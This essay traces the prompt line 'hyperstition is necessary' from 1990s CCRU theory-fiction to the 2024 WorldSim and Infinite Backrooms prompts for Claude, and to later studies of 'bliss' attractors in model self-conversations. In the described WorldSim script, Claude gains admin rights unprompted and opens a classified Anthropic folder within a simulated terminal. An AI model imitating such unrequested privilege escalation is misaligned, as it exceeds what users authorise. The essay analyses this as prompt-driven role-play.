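# "Hyperstition is necessary": the history of a prompt line

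## The line, and what "hyperstition" meant in the 1990s

"Hyperstition is necessary" is a phrase from a prompt that people began giving to Claude 3, Anthropic's family of large language models, in March 2024. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. With this prompt, the user has the model act as a computer terminal. The part people remember reads "capital letters and punctuation are optional meaning is optional hyperstition is necessary". The GitHub user eggsyntax saved a full copy on 19 March in *Claude worldsim (sysprompt)* (2024).

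Most people know the line from the Infinite Backrooms, Andy Ayrey's published conversations between instances of Claude, but Karan Malhotra had written it days earlier for a prompt called WorldSim. Other copies soon circulated, including a first-person version that the GitHub user bartman081523 posted in April in *claude cmd prompt + conv* (2024). That version also permitted ASCII art.

Lower-case letters and missing full stops are easy to understand as a matter of style. "Meaning is optional" is stranger, but it is still a permission. The only thing the prompt requires of the model is hyperstition, a word that most readers have never seen and that the prompt doesn't explain.

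A system prompt is text that someone gives to a language model before a conversation to set how it should behave. Most are mundane; Willison (2026) quotes a passage from the one for Claude Opus 5 that supplies news from after the model's training data ended, so that the model does not get it wrong. A CLI, or command-line interface, is a text screen on which a user types commands and reads the computer's replies. In eggsyntax's copy of the prompt, the user types a command to change folders, and Claude answers with a list of made-up folders. The prompt also describes the human as "interfacing with the simulator directly". The simulator is the underlying model, seen as able to play any character or setting, as opposed to the assistant, the helpful character that a company trains a chatbot to play. LLM whisperers are people who explore models through long, odd conversations and prompts like this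 one, mostly in public on X.

The word "hyperstition" is older than the whisperers' use of it. It comes from the circle of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU, or Ccru as its members often wrote it), a collective formed at Warwick University in England in October 1995. Simon Reynolds, who visited the group for a magazine feature in the late 1990s, writes in *Renegade Academia* (2009) that the university intended the unit for Sadie Plant, a theorist of digital culture, who quit in March 1997 before the paperwork was finished. Nick Land, a philosophy lecturer, ran it for its last official year. Andrew Benjamin, the department's director of graduate studies, told Reynolds that officially the CCRU had never existed, but admitted that there was an office with its name on the door about 50 metres down the corridor. The members then moved to rooms above a Body Shop in nearby Leamington Spa.

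There they wrote what they called theory-fiction, which mixed French philosophy, cyberpunk novels, dance music, horror stories and home-made numerology in the same paragraph. Anyone looking for a definition in these texts has to allow for this mixture, and for the invented characters who state many of the group's ideas. It is often impossible to tell how seriously those ideas are meant.

### The four-part definition

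The best-known definition has four parts. Simon O'Sullivan's *Accelerationism, Hyperstition and Myth-Science* quotes it from an archived page of the CCRU's website. The page's address includes "Syzygy", the name of a show that the CCRU and the art collective Orphan Drift put on at a London gallery. The show ran from 26 February to 28 March 1999, according to Orphan Drift Archive's *Syzygy* page.

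A hyperstition is, to begin with, an "element of effective culture that makes itself real", where "effective" means having effects. A story, a brand or a forecast can lead people to act in ways that bring about what it describes. *Lemurian Time War*, a story in the Ccru's collected *Writings 1997–2003* (2015), has a shorter version, "fictions that make themselves real". A historian or an economist could accept this much without believing in anything occult.

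Hyperstition is also a "fictional quantity functional as a time-travelling device". The claim is that a future thing acts on the past, through a fiction, to bring about its own construction. Ruined Chapel's *Book Review CCRU Writings 1997–2003* (2025) offers a tame reading, in which people who expect a super-intelligent AI conclude that they had better help to create it. Their belief makes the AI more likely, so "with a lot of literary license" one can describe the AI as planting the belief from the future. Land seems to have meant more than that. *Pensare sull'orlo del collasso*, an Italian article on Land's philosophy of time, attributes to Land the view that the future is no less given than the past and can interfere with the present.

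"Coincidence intensifier" is the most obscure of the four phrases, and the group's own numerology best illustrates it. In Ccru's *Glossary* each letter has a value, from A = 10 to Z = 35, so the name CCRU comes to 12 + 12 + 27 + 30 = 81. In 2002 Microsoft was advertising an internet service called MSN8, which also comes to 81 (22 + 28 + 23 + 8). A woman (almost certainly invented) called the advertisements a sign that the CCRU now controlled "the emerging planet-mind", and the group solemnly confirmed the "affinity" in its reply. Four letters can only add up to between 40 and 140, so such matches are common. But someone who already has the story in mind will notice them, and each one makes the story feel truer. O'Sullivan treats coincidence as a secondary effect of the time loop, which seems right.

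The last element is the "call to the Old Ones". In the stories of the American horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, the Old Ones are ancient alien beings who held the Earth before humans did, and whose worshippers work for their return. The CCRU's glossary makes them microbial powers that return half a billion years after free oxygen poisoned the planet. On this view, human minds are "mere incubators", and people think they are making up a fiction and then making it real while something inhuman uses them to get in. Land illustrated this with John Carpenter's film *In the Mouth of Madness*, which has a line about a writer who believed he was inventing what "they" had been dictating all along.

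### From story to fact

Land gave a plainer account in a 2009 interview with Delphi Carstens, which Carstens published as *Hyperstition*. Carstens was writing a thesis on the subject and asked for an explanation that an ordinary academic supervisor could follow. Land described hyperstition as "a positive feedback circuit including culture as a component". In positive feedback, the output of a process returns as input and increases it, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. Land added that superstitions are "merely false beliefs", whereas hyperstitions help to make themselves true just by existing as ideas.

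Land's main example was cyberspace, which the CCRU also used. Land covers it in one sentence, about a fictional idea that helped to draw in investment. Spelled out, the loop would go something like this:

1. In the early 1980s William Gibson writes fiction in which people plug their minds into a shared landscape of data, called cyberspace. Nothing like it exists.
2. Programmers, journalists and investors read Gibson, or pick up the word second-hand, and start to talk about real computer networks as the beginnings of that place.
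3. Some of them act on the picture. They found companies, buy shares and write software.
4. The networks grow until people shop, argue and work on them, and the word now has something to refer to.
5. The novels look like forecasts. The next vision of that sort gets more attention and more money, and the loop runs again.

None of these steps requires magic, but it is unclear how much the story contributed. Engineers had been linking computers since the 1960s, and electronic mail and online trade would have attracted money even if Gibson had written nothing. Land claimed only that the fiction "contributed", and neither he nor the CCRU tried to estimate how much.

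Land's other big example, Jerusalem, is more convincing. By treating it as a holy city with a special destiny, the monotheistic religions secured the cultural and political investment that gave it one. A city's holiness consists largely in how people treat it, so belief can produce most of it directly. The same is true of market confidence, which Land also mentions. But people have to build a computer network, and belief can at most get them to try.

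Land conceded that fictions turn into truths only under "favorable" circumstances "whose exact nature requires further investigation". Flying cars, for example, appeared in decades of enthusiastic fiction but have not become common. The concession is a large one because, without an account of the favourable circumstances, nobody can identify a hyperstition until it has succeeded.

### How it differs from a self-fulfilling prophecy

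As people now use the word, a hyperstition is often just a self-fulfilling prophecy. The standard example of such a prophecy is a bank run. A rumour spreads that a bank will fail, depositors rush to take out their money, and the bank fails. An article on the website 421 points out that the causes here run in the normal order, because the imagined run leads to the withdrawals and the withdrawals lead to the real one. The article then insists that a hyperstition "goes further". Land called hyperstition the "experimental (techno-)science of self-fulfilling prophecies", which suggests producing them deliberately.

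The CCRU's hyperstition differs from an ordinary self-fulfilling prophecy, such as a bank run started by a rumour, in two ways. First, it works backwards in time. For a bank run to be a hyperstition in the full sense, the failed bank would have to be the source of the rumour. The second difference, which people mention much less, is about belief. A bank run happens only if depositors believe the rumour, but the CCRU recommended "unbelief", which meant treating every picture of reality, including the official one, as provisional, and using a fiction for what it could do. The group's *Lemurian Time War* distinguishes this from the dismissive postmodern view that nothing is real, because people who practise hyperstition care a great deal about how far a given fiction has become real.

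Loose use of the word drops almost all of this, including the reversed time, the numerology, the unbelief and the Old Ones. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Lemurian Time War by Ccru*, reduces hyperstition to a concept that, once someone conceives of it, "brings itself into existence". People who write about AI usually mean something even narrower, that stories about how AI behaves may affect how it behaves, and researchers have since tested versions of that claim on training text. O'Sullivan noticed left-wing political theorists making the same kind of cuts years earlier. In a 2013 essay, Alex Williams kept the self-realising narratives and the feedback loops but left out the Old Ones. O'Sullivan suspects that myth made the left uneasy because it has so often served the reactionary right.

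The pruned idea has the advantage that one can check it. It also hardly needs a new word.

### Critics

Some of the sharpest criticism of hyperstition comes from people who like the idea. Martel (2021) wrote *The Hegemony of Hyperstition*, a University of Chicago dissertation, partly in the CCRU's style. It calls the theory "underdeveloped" and fairly simple once one ignores its "handwaving" about occult practices. Martel's more serious criticism is that hyperstition does not distinguish a sacred text from a novel, or a hoax from a discovery. Critics can therefore apply it to anything, which Martel considers both its power and its weakness.

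Ruined Chapel makes a similar complaint about the CCRU's "cavalier approach" to fiction and reality, and says that the group saw no difference between them. That is only partly fair, because *Lemurian Time War* emphasises degrees of realisation. But the group also wrote in a 2001 message to a French interviewer that a universe, a religion and a hoax do not differ in principle, which is some evidence that it did not care about the distinction.

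People close to the group also had doubts, though about its work in general rather than the word "hyperstition". Benjamin told Reynolds that "cyber-theory" was a meaningless term. Reynolds's earlier profile, *Simon's interview with CCRU (1998)* (2005), reports that Plant, who had started the group, could not accept the "numerical mysticism" that followed her departure.

Hyperstition may be just a grand name for hype, and the CCRU more or less agreed. Carstens's *Hyperstition* (2010) quotes the group's website as saying that hype "actually makes things happen" and that what is not real now may be real later. In a mock review of its own work, the group put the American stock-market mania of the time on a par with ancient sorcery. *Who's Afraid of (Left) Hyperstitions?*, by Avanessian and Hennig, derives the word from "hype" and "superstition". If hyperstition adds anything to hype, it is the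 claim that no human is really in charge of it. That claim rests on the Old Ones and on time running backward, which the CCRU described in stories but gave no evidence for.

### Who coined it, and when

The usual answer is Nick Land, in a 1995 issue of a publication called *Catacomic*. The date is shaky. It appears in Carstens's 2010 essay, which cites "Catacomic (1995:1)" for the four-part definition, and several things count against it:

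- By its own account the CCRU only began in October 1995, which leaves three months.
- Carstens also gives 1995 as the date of *Meltdown*, another text by Land, so the year may have slipped from one citation to the other. This is a guess.
- In the 2009 interview Carstens described the *Catacomic* as linking hyperstition to the Old Ones and to the Nommo, water spirits of the Dogon people of West Africa. That sounds like the CCRU's mythology of the lost continent of Lemuria, and the group said that it came upon Lemuria while producing Syzygy, the show of early 1999.
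- Reynolds's 1998 profile runs to several pages, with long quotations from members, and the word is not in it.

The earliest dated use is in *Cybergothic Hyperstition* (1998), a piece of fiction signed Iris Carver. Near Future Laboratory, a design newsletter, traces the glossary's wording of the definition to a 1999 issue of the group's journal, *Abstract Culture*. Members may well have been saying the word for years before they printed it.

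The evidence that Land himself coined the word is stronger than the evidence for the date, but it isn't conclusive. O'Sullivan credits Land by name, while Carstens's essay credits the collective. The foreword to the 2015 collection denies that anyone is in a position to accept attribution for the group's work. Martel reports two accounts of how the word was formed, one that it joins "hyper" to "superstition" and another that it joins "hyper" directly to "stition", with the pun as a bonus, but finds no real evidence for either. In *Lemurian Time War*, the CCRU traces the term to the Cthulhu Club, a fictional circle of Lovecraft readers that it invented and set just after the Second World War.

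## Who wrote the line: the WorldSim prompt of March 2024

Karan Malhotra of the AI company Nous Research posted the WorldSim prompt on X as @karan4d on 15 March 2024. Andy Ayrey's Infinite Backrooms, which are often credited with the line, followed on 19 March. According to Know Your Meme's *Claude Backrooms*, the Backrooms used Malhotra's prompt.

Know Your Meme is an encyclopedia of internet culture that takes submissions from users, and this entry carries a notice that it is still under review, so the date is worth checking. X builds the time of posting into the number of each post, and a small program by tmc (2024), in *worldsim*, links to Malhotra's. The number works out at 03:09 UTC on 16 March, which was still the evening of 15 March in the United States. The order of events is then:

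- **7 March:** Willison (2024), in *The Claude 3 system prompt, explained*, links to a thread on X in which Amanda Askell of Anthropic sets out the system prompt that Malhotra went on to imitate.
- **16 March, 03:09 UTC:** Malhotra posts WorldSim.
- **19 March, about 04:00 UTC:** This is the time in the file name of an early Backrooms conversation, if the number there is an ordinary computer timestamp. Ayrey announces the project the same day.
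- **19 March, evening:** eggsyntax saves the full prompt on GitHub at 20:01, and tmc's program follows at 21:32 UTC.
- **20 March:** Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Imperial College London, holds a long conversation with Claude 3 Opus, using a prompt that WorldSim inspired. Shanahan and Singler (2024), in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, analyse the result and credit Malhotra.

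So the prompt is about three days older than the earliest trace of the Backrooms. Copies without Malhotra's name help explain how the credit moved. The copy that eggsyntax saved has "worldsim" in its title but no author. The one that bartman081523 posted in April has the line directly above the Backrooms' invitation to Claude, and leaves out both Malhotra and WorldSim. Nous Research later gave WorldSim its own website, and its *Simulators* lists WorldSim beside programs such as Doomscroll.

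### The prompt, clause by clause

Malhotra explained the wording in a talk in San Francisco, which the podcast Latent Space published in April 2024. *WebSim, WorldSim, and The Summer of Simulative AI* (2024) has a shortened version of the talk, and *This World Does Not Exist* is a machine transcript of a longer version.

The prompt opens with "Assistant is in a CLI mood today." The third person comes from Anthropic. The Decoder's *Why Anthropic's Claude 3 seems more human than other chatbots* reprints the system prompt that Askell had published, which begins "The assistant is Claude, created by Anthropic." Anthropic's *System Prompts* shows that the prompt for the much later Claude Haiku 4.5 begins with the same words. People writing prompts for GPT-4, OpenAI's model of the time, usually addressed it as "you". Malhotra concluded from the third person that Askell, too, saw the assistant as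 a character that one could describe to whatever was playing it. This is a guess about Askell's reasons, which the published prompt doesn't confirm.

The word "mood" came from trial and error. Malhotra found it "pretty effective weirdly" and suggested replacing "CLI" with "poetic" or "prose" to push the model in other directions, but advised against "violent". He gave no comparison with other wordings, so by "effective" he presumably meant that it worked when he tried it.

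The prompt then states that the human is "interfacing with the simulator directly", and the rest of the prompt depends on this statement. After it, Malhotra stops using capitals and commas, which gives the model a sample of the style the prompt permits. He said the clauses that make capital letters, punctuation and meaning optional are there to tell the model to "let go a little bit".

The sentence ends with the claims that hyperstition is necessary and that the terminal "lets the truths speak through", followed by the words "the load is on". Malhotra called this "just a poetic phrasing", meant to make the model comfortable enough to act as a terminal. He didn't define hyperstition for the audience or say why it was necessary.

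Partway through this explanation, Malhotra says "I removed that part", and it is unclear what he meant. He reads out "hyperstition is necessary", starts on "the terminal", makes the remark, and then reads the clause about the terminal in full. The podcast's own transcript joins all this with commas. The machine transcript puts a full stop after "necessary", which suggests that he had cut something about the terminal, but the punctuation in both transcripts is a guess. He may have meant the hyperstition clause or some words about the terminal that no longer appear, or he may have lost his place. If he had dropped the hyperstition clause from the version on the screen, he evidently thought that WorldSim worked without it. But the GitHub copies from March and April both include that clause.

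### Talking to the simulator

Knowing what a language model does with a prompt helps explain what Malhotra was trying to do. Shanahan and Singler use the example of "Once upon a time". The model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and "there" gets a high one. The system picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. Repeating this might produce "there was a fierce dragon". A chatbot works the same way, except that the text is laid out like a play, with labels showing who is speaking, and the model writes one of the parts.

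In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. The most likely next word depends on the kind of text that came before, so the pretrained model will continue almost anything with more of the same kind. Malhotra's examples were tweets and forum posts. Given several of either, the model will probably write more of them. Post-training then teaches it to produce one character, the assistant, nearly all the time. As Malhotra put it, the assistant "isn't the weights" (the numbers that make up the model) but something they produce.

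This way of thinking goes back to "Simulators", a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* summarises it by comparing GPT, the family of models janus was writing about, to physics. Physics determines how events play out according to natural law, and GPT determines how texts play out "according to the rules and genres of language". The article repeats a story from the essay about a user who asked a model a question and got a stupid answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question and got a smart one. The model had switched from completing one sort of text to completing another, without learning anything in between.

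Malhotra doesn't name janus in the talk. But he credits "a few other people" with inspiring his view of the assistant and mentions the simulator "that we always keep hearing about", so janus's influence seems clear enough.

WorldSim applies the idea to a model that has already been post-trained. Malhotra thought that GPT-4's training had fixed the assistant so firmly that users had to trick or bully their way past it, whereas they could "kindly coax" Claude into making the assistant less prominent. A terminal suits this because a record of a session consists of commands, file names and output, which leaves little room for a helpful character to appear. As Latent Space notes, Jonas Degrave had already got ChatGPT to imitate a whole computer not long after its release. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher whom the podcast interviewed about WorldSim, liked the change from "agents to interact with"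 to environments.

I would not take "directly" literally, and Malhotra didn't quite either, adding "or at least what I like to consider directly". The model behind WorldSim was ordinary Claude 3, with all its post-training. Shanahan and Singler suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a part, and on that view the terminal is a different part from the assistant. The analogy with physics supports the same reading, since people can talk to things that obey gravity but not to gravity itself. The sentence about the simulator is probably wrong as a description, but it can still work as a prompt because the natural continuation of a text in which someone is typing to a simulator is whatever a simulator would print.

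### The session that comes with it

In eggsyntax's copy of WorldSim, the one-paragraph prompt comes first, followed by a log-in line for a user named "simulator" on a machine named "anthropic", and then a longer scripted conversation of several hundred words. In that conversation, the human has five commands and Claude has the rest of the text.

The first three commands are identical, and each is only an instruction to move up one folder. Claude does this, but it also types commands of its own. It lists the files, then lists them again, including hidden ones. By the third reply it has asked for administrator rights, supplied a secret password and found a folder named `.hidden_truths`. "I didn't ask Claude to do any of that," Malhotra told the audience.

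Malhotra ignored the hidden truths and asked for a folder of companies. Claude listed six, from Apple to Anthropic, opened Anthropic's folder without being asked, and found a classified folder inside containing `constitution.txt`, `god_mode.py` and `world_sim.exe`. The last command in the script runs `world_sim.exe`. Claude counts down to the Big Bang and prints a menu for creating, destroying and querying things. It then uses the menu itself to switch consciousness on, prints a warning about "existential risks for simulated entities", and creates a universe.

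Malhotra's explanation was that Claude had predicted him well and could tell that he wanted to see something. He also guessed that it opened Anthropic's folder out of interest in the company that made it. I find a more ordinary explanation more convincing. The prompt had already mentioned a simulator, a machine named after Anthropic, and truths speaking through a terminal. A folder of hidden truths and a world simulator in Anthropic's secret files are close to the obvious next items. Films and stories about hackers also tend to include such discoveries once somebody starts exploring an unfamiliar computer.

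Claude was only simulating a computer, as two mistakes show. Someone on Twitter told Malhotra that `.exe` is a Windows format and that one doesn't run such files on that sort of system. He replied, with some swearing, that it worked. Shanahan misspelled the name of an imaginary file when asking Claude to run it, and Claude ran it anyway. A real computer would have reported that the file didn't exist.

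The script also matters because anyone who pastes in the whole thing gives Claude a conversation in which it has apparently already broken into the classified folder and made a universe, and Claude carries on from there. Malhotra said that people who built their own WorldSim would probably get something quite different, and that he had shared this version so that everyone could have the same commands. What Claude improvised for him became part of everyone else's prompt. Those several hundred words of example are more likely to explain why WorldSim behaves as it does than the three words about hyperstition.

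### Doctrine or style?

"Hyperstition is necessary" could be a statement of belief, in which case the line would instruct the model to produce fictions that make themselves real. This reading has some support, since WorldSim users create a thing by typing that it exists. Malhotra also very likely knew what the word meant, because it was in use around him. Shanahan and Singler point out that Nous Research called itself "The AI Accelerator Company", and they trace hyperstition to accelerationism, the view that people should speed up technological change to transform society.

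Alternatively, the word "hyperstition" could be there for its effect on the model's writing. Unlike "necessary", which occurs in every kind of text, it is rare and turns up mostly in theory-fiction, in writing about the occult, and in discussions of both. A model given the word in a prompt will therefore probably predict more text of that kind.

Malhotra's account supports the view that the word was a stylistic choice. He covered it in one sentence about poetic phrasing and loosening the model up, which would be an odd way to treat a creed. But he didn't say that he picked it because it was rare, or that he expected it to make the model write in a particular genre. That explanation is an inference, though it fits what he said and how models work.

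Claude 3 had certainly learned the word's associations. When Shanahan asked it about hyperstition in a fairly sober conversation about consciousness, it correctly credited the CCRU and soon wrote about ideas that "infect and transform the fabric of the real". In the wilder conversation of 20 March, it described the group as "casting sigils and spells". But Shanahan had been encouraging this kind of talk in both conversations, and asking a model about a word prompts those associations much more strongly than including the word in a system prompt.

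WorldSim's output could also be mystical with very little encouragement. In the sample that tmc published, the user lists the files and opens a README, about the most boring thing one can do at a terminal. Claude's README announces that "REALITY IS MALLEABLE" and tells the reader to "ASCEND TO THE GODHEAD". (It is all in capitals. In bartman081523's copy, much of Claude's narration is in lower case, so the model seems to have taken "optional" at its word.)

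There are two reasons to doubt that the word "hyperstition" was responsible for the spiritual themes in these conversations. Shanahan's variant of the prompt left out the hyperstition clause, and the conversation still filled up with gods and apocalypse. This evidence is limited, because Shanahan supplied much of the mythology, including a request for Maitreya, the future Buddha. The better evidence is a forum post, *Is Claude a Mystic?*, whose author asked Claude Opus to simulate a text adventure called "Banana Quest". Nothing in the request was spiritual, but over a long run the game reached what the same author's *Claude's Dark Spiritual AI Futurism* calls New Age themes, such as a cosmic dance of creation and destruction. The author published selected parts of one run, which show that Claude could reach such themes without the word, but not how often this happens.

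The wording of a prompt still matters a great deal. The banana experiment's author found its tone very different from what janus and others were reporting with their own prompts. Shanahan and Singler saw a similar effect on a smaller scale when Claude whispered its replies after Shanahan whispered, and stopped when he stopped. My best guess is that "hyperstition" pushed a model already inclined to mysticism towards a variety with more sigils and fewer cosmic dances.

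That spring, people were quick to credit single phrases with large effects. The Decoder suggested that Claude 3 seemed self-aware because its system prompt compared it to a "highly informed individual", but in context that phrase is about how to answer questions on recent events. Testing what "hyperstition is necessary" does would require running WorldSim many times with and without the clause and comparing the results. Malhotra reported no such test. Shanahan and Singler used an improvised mixture of tricks in their own prompt. They wrote that only a systematic study could establish how those tricks had shaped the conversation, and they left that study to others.

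## The Infinite Backrooms and its copies

Andy Ayrey took the WorldSim prompt and replaced the person at the keyboard with a second Claude. If one Claude pretends to be a command line and another uses it, Ayrey wrote on X, "things get very weird very fast". Know Your Meme quotes that post and the message that opened one of the first conversations. The rest of the wording in the steps below comes from an open-source replication on GitHub, built to run the same experiment with OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. The replication's logs date from October to December 2024, so Ayrey's version may have differed in places.

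1. A person writes to the first Claude, which has no system prompt, and invites it to try a simulated command line. The message mentions that another Claude found the experience "quite expansive and illuminating" and encourages this one to explore "the boundaries of your cognition". It also gives Claude a stop signal, ^C, in case "things get too intense". (Pressing Control and C together is the usual way to interrupt a program.)
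2. Claude accepts. In the replication the acceptance is part of the script, so the model starts out with a record of having already said yes.
3. The person announces that the simulation is beginning and asks Claude to stay in character, because paragraphs of reflection "mess things up". The message ends with a terminal prompt waiting for a command.
4. The second Claude gets Malhotra's paragraph as its system prompt, including "hyperstition is necessary", plus a sentence permitting ASCII art, which means pictures made of typed characters.
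5. A program passes each model's output to the other as if a user had typed it. This goes on until one of them sends the stop signal or somebody switches the program off.
6. Ayrey publishes the transcripts on a website.

Only the Claude that plays the terminal ever sees the line about hyperstition. In the replication it also doesn't get Malhotra's long sample session, with its classified folders and its Big Bang. It has one paragraph to go on when the first command arrives, so each clause ought to count for more than it did in WorldSim. (One clause is now false, since the "human" who is interfacing with the simulator is another Claude.)

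The replication's author made two small changes. The stop signal became ^C^C, because a single ^C is often a sensible thing to type at a terminal. The author also cut a promise that a person would guide the conversation, because it wasn't always true and the author didn't want to be "dishonest to the models".

### What the Claudes wrote

The conversation that Know Your Meme quotes is from the first day, and it reached the subject of the end of the world within a few turns. The first Claude typed a fragment of a command. The second answered in lower case, without punctuation, that reality is "a flickering illusion" and capitalism "a doomsday device". It then switched to capitals for "THE ESCHATON EMERGES FROM THE SIMULATION", followed by some ASCII art. "Eschaton" is a theological term for the end of the world.

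Another example from 19 March is a gentler and funnier joke about reincarnation and rebooting. The writer janus, who posts on X as @repligate, shared an ending in which the first Claude logs out with "Namaste" and the second shuts the machine down. The computer is named maya, Sanskrit for illusion, and the password belongs to a user called samsara, the cycle of rebirth. The machine then restarts with a version of Linux named after shunyata, the Buddhist idea of emptiness.

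By early April the site had more than 200 conversations. Know Your Meme reproduces part of the list, and if the numbers in the file names are timestamps, five conversations began within 51 minutes in the early hours of 26 March (UTC). At that rate, 200 conversations would take less than two days.

Ayrey's announcement got over 1,200 likes in two weeks. @KatanHya made a meme in which a character from the sitcom *Seinfeld* says "It's awake, Jerry" amid terminal text that invokes Lovecraft's monster Cthulhu. It is unclear whether Claude or @KatanHya added the reference to Cthulhu. Some readers on Reddit were sceptical. According to Know Your Meme, fans took the transcripts as evidence that AI was becoming conscious. They are poor evidence, because Claude is asked in the invitation to explore its own cognition and told that the last Claude enjoyed doing so.

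@repligate noticed that the conversations kept returning to the same themes. On 3 April another user, @deepfates, called the Backrooms "pretty shallow" and complained of "refusals, ominous warnings, tidy endings". @deepfates blamed Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a written list of principles, and asked for "a wild alien beast" instead. Both users may have been reacting to the same repetition, which is interesting the first few times but formulaic after a hundred transcripts.

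### Words that come back

The conversation titles are the first sign that the line affected the output. They read like verse, and three of the five legible ones contain a form of "hyperstition": "hyperstitional truths", "hyperstitious whispers" and a "hyperstitional dreamscape". One of these three also contains "truth as optional syntax", which is very close to "meaning is optional". But five titles from one night are a small sample, and a person or a separate model may have written them.

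The replication's logs are better evidence because they contain whole sessions. Eight used the terminal set-up. In two of them Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the role of the explorer, refused to take part at all. The line can't have caused that, since the explorer never sees it. The author suspected the missing promise of human guidance. Of the six sessions that got going, five contain the word "hyperstition":

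- **GPT-4o with GPT-4o, twice.** In one session the terminal's README file begins "welcome to the hyperstition simulator", and a to-do list includes writing "a hyperstition script". In the other, the terminal announces "HYPERSTITION AWAITS" during a treasure hunt whose password is "Somewhere Over The Rainbow".
- **Claude 3 Opus exploring, o1-preview as the terminal, three times.** One session has a folder called `hyperstition` and another has a program called `hyperstition.exe`, which reports "reality distortion at 42%". The third has whispering files and a good deal of rhyming verse, but not the word.
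- **Claude 3 Opus with itself.** This is the closest to what Ayrey ran. Asked for its status, the terminal reports "Belief Warfare: WIDESPREAD" and an active "hypersigil", a work of art meant to act as a spell. The explorer stopped it after four commands.

A similar thing happened with one of Google's models. *Prompt Library README* describes a collection of prompts on GitHub, one of which contains the line word for word, above a welcome text about the infinite backrooms. The collection also includes an answer from Gemini Experimental 1114 that opens with "HYPERSTITION ENGAGED. THE LOAD IS ON." The owner says only that the prompt behind it was custom, but "the load is on" is such an odd phrase that it almost certainly came from Malhotra's sentence. The rest of the answer is a fairly conventional essay, with lettered headings, about someone who discovers that they are human and not a machine,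 and it closes with "The load is on".

So the line does put its own vocabulary into the output. A claim that narrow doesn't really need a control group, because models hardly ever use the word "hyperstition" unprompted. It is also a minor claim, since a terminal whose prompt called something else necessary would probably have a folder named after that instead.

It is harder to tell whether the line changes what the conversations are about. In the replication's logs, the choice of model seems to matter at least as much. With the same prompt, Opus wrote about conspiracy theories and magic, while o1-preview tended to write about voids, emptiness and becoming one with the cosmos. In the longest o1-preview session, the explorer eventually typed `exit`, the terminal closed, and the two models spent the rest of the log thanking each other.

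### Claude without the prompt

In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card for Claude 4, a document about how a new model behaves in tests. In one test, Anthropic's researchers connected two instances of Claude Opus 4 and gave them almost no instructions, only remarks such as "You have complete freedom". The setup included no terminal, no invitation to explore cognition and no mention of hyperstition.

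In 90–100% of the conversations, the two Claudes quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations were about cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank space to represent silence. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, "consciousness" appeared in every one and averaged 96 uses, compared with 60 for "dance" and 54 for "eternal". One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji, a figure Anthropic noted was not a typo.

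Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points. Opus 4 reached it within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, although the testers had given it specific and sometimes harmful tasks. One example starts with plans for a criminal network and ends with "The gateless gate stands open."

Anthropic hadn't trained for this and found it surprising, but it cited earlier reports of it on X. The first is a post by @repligate whose ID number dates it to 19 March 2024, the day the Backrooms launched. Anthropic evidently thought people were seeing the same phenomenon that spring.

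All this makes it hard to attribute the Buddhism or the talk of consciousness to the line. Claude 3 Opus could also discuss such things before Malhotra posted WorldSim. Shanahan (2024), in *A Conversation on Consciousness with Anthropic's Claude*, had it do so on 6 and 7 March. That conversation began with a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get a model past its usual limits, so it shows that Claude could discuss these subjects but not that it drifts towards them.

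The line may have had some effect, since the Backrooms differed from Anthropic's test in tone and speed. In Anthropic's test, Opus 4 "almost never referenced supernatural entities", and its mysticism was warm and vaguely Eastern. The Backrooms had some of that too, but also doomsday and, in the replication, hypersigils. Anthropic's Claudes reached the spiritual material gradually, and when they could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before reaching it. Ayrey's Claudes also had a stop signal, but they reached the eschaton within a few turns. The prompt could explain both differences. But the models were different too, and the prompt contains much besides the clause about hyperstition, so how much that clause contributed is unknown.

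### Small pushes in a loop

The usual explanation of the bliss attractor makes the effect of a single clause harder to guess. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares it to asking an image model to copy a picture hundreds of times. Each copy adds a slight bias to the last, until the bias takes over the picture. On this account, Anthropic trained Claude to be compassionate and open-minded, which made it "kind of a hippie". Nobody would notice this bias in a single answer about flatworm genetics, but it builds up when two copies of Claude talk only to each other, because nothing corrects it.

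This explains the mysticism without assuming any special prompt. It also implies that a small influence can have a large effect if it is present from the start, and the system prompt is present at every turn. If the word "hyperstition" made each reply slightly more occult, the difference could grow large over a long conversation.

*models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a LessWrong post about similar experiments on many models, tentatively offers another theory. In this theory, the repetitive text takes a model so far from anything in its post-training that the assistant persona gradually gives way to the habits of the pretrained model. If that is right, a long enough conversation may do by itself what Malhotra's sentence about the simulator was meant to do.

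Whatever the mechanism, how a long conversation changes depends on the model. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) scored the emotional tone of messages early and late in long conversations. Grok 4.1's score for neutral tone rose from 0.66 to 0.79, while Claude Haiku's fell from 0.57 to 0.46.

Even within the Claude family the pattern has changed. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises a repeat of the test on seven models, reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April. The bliss ending occurred in 32% of conversations between copies of Opus 4.1 but did not occur in the 4.5 models or later ones. Sonnet 4.6's conversations ended in exchanges of single emoji 66% of the time. Mythos Preview most often discussed uncertainty, and 55% of its conversations ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why neither side could stop.

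*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) seems to contradict this. In that study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still reached the bliss attractor in the first half of its dialogues, as did models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The disagreement may be mostly about definitions. The study counts "symbolic compression" as bliss, so two models swapping single emoji could well qualify. Sonnet 4.5 also classified the dialogues, including its own. It wasn't among the seven models in Anthropic's repeat.

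### Taking the clause out

The line's presence or absence makes the most striking difference with GPT-4o, which produced the hyperstition simulator when the prompt included it. A commenter found GPT-4o "pretty boring" in the LessWrong post's set-up, which lacked the line. The two copies gave each other advice on stakeholder engagement in education, including kickoff meetings and feedback loops.

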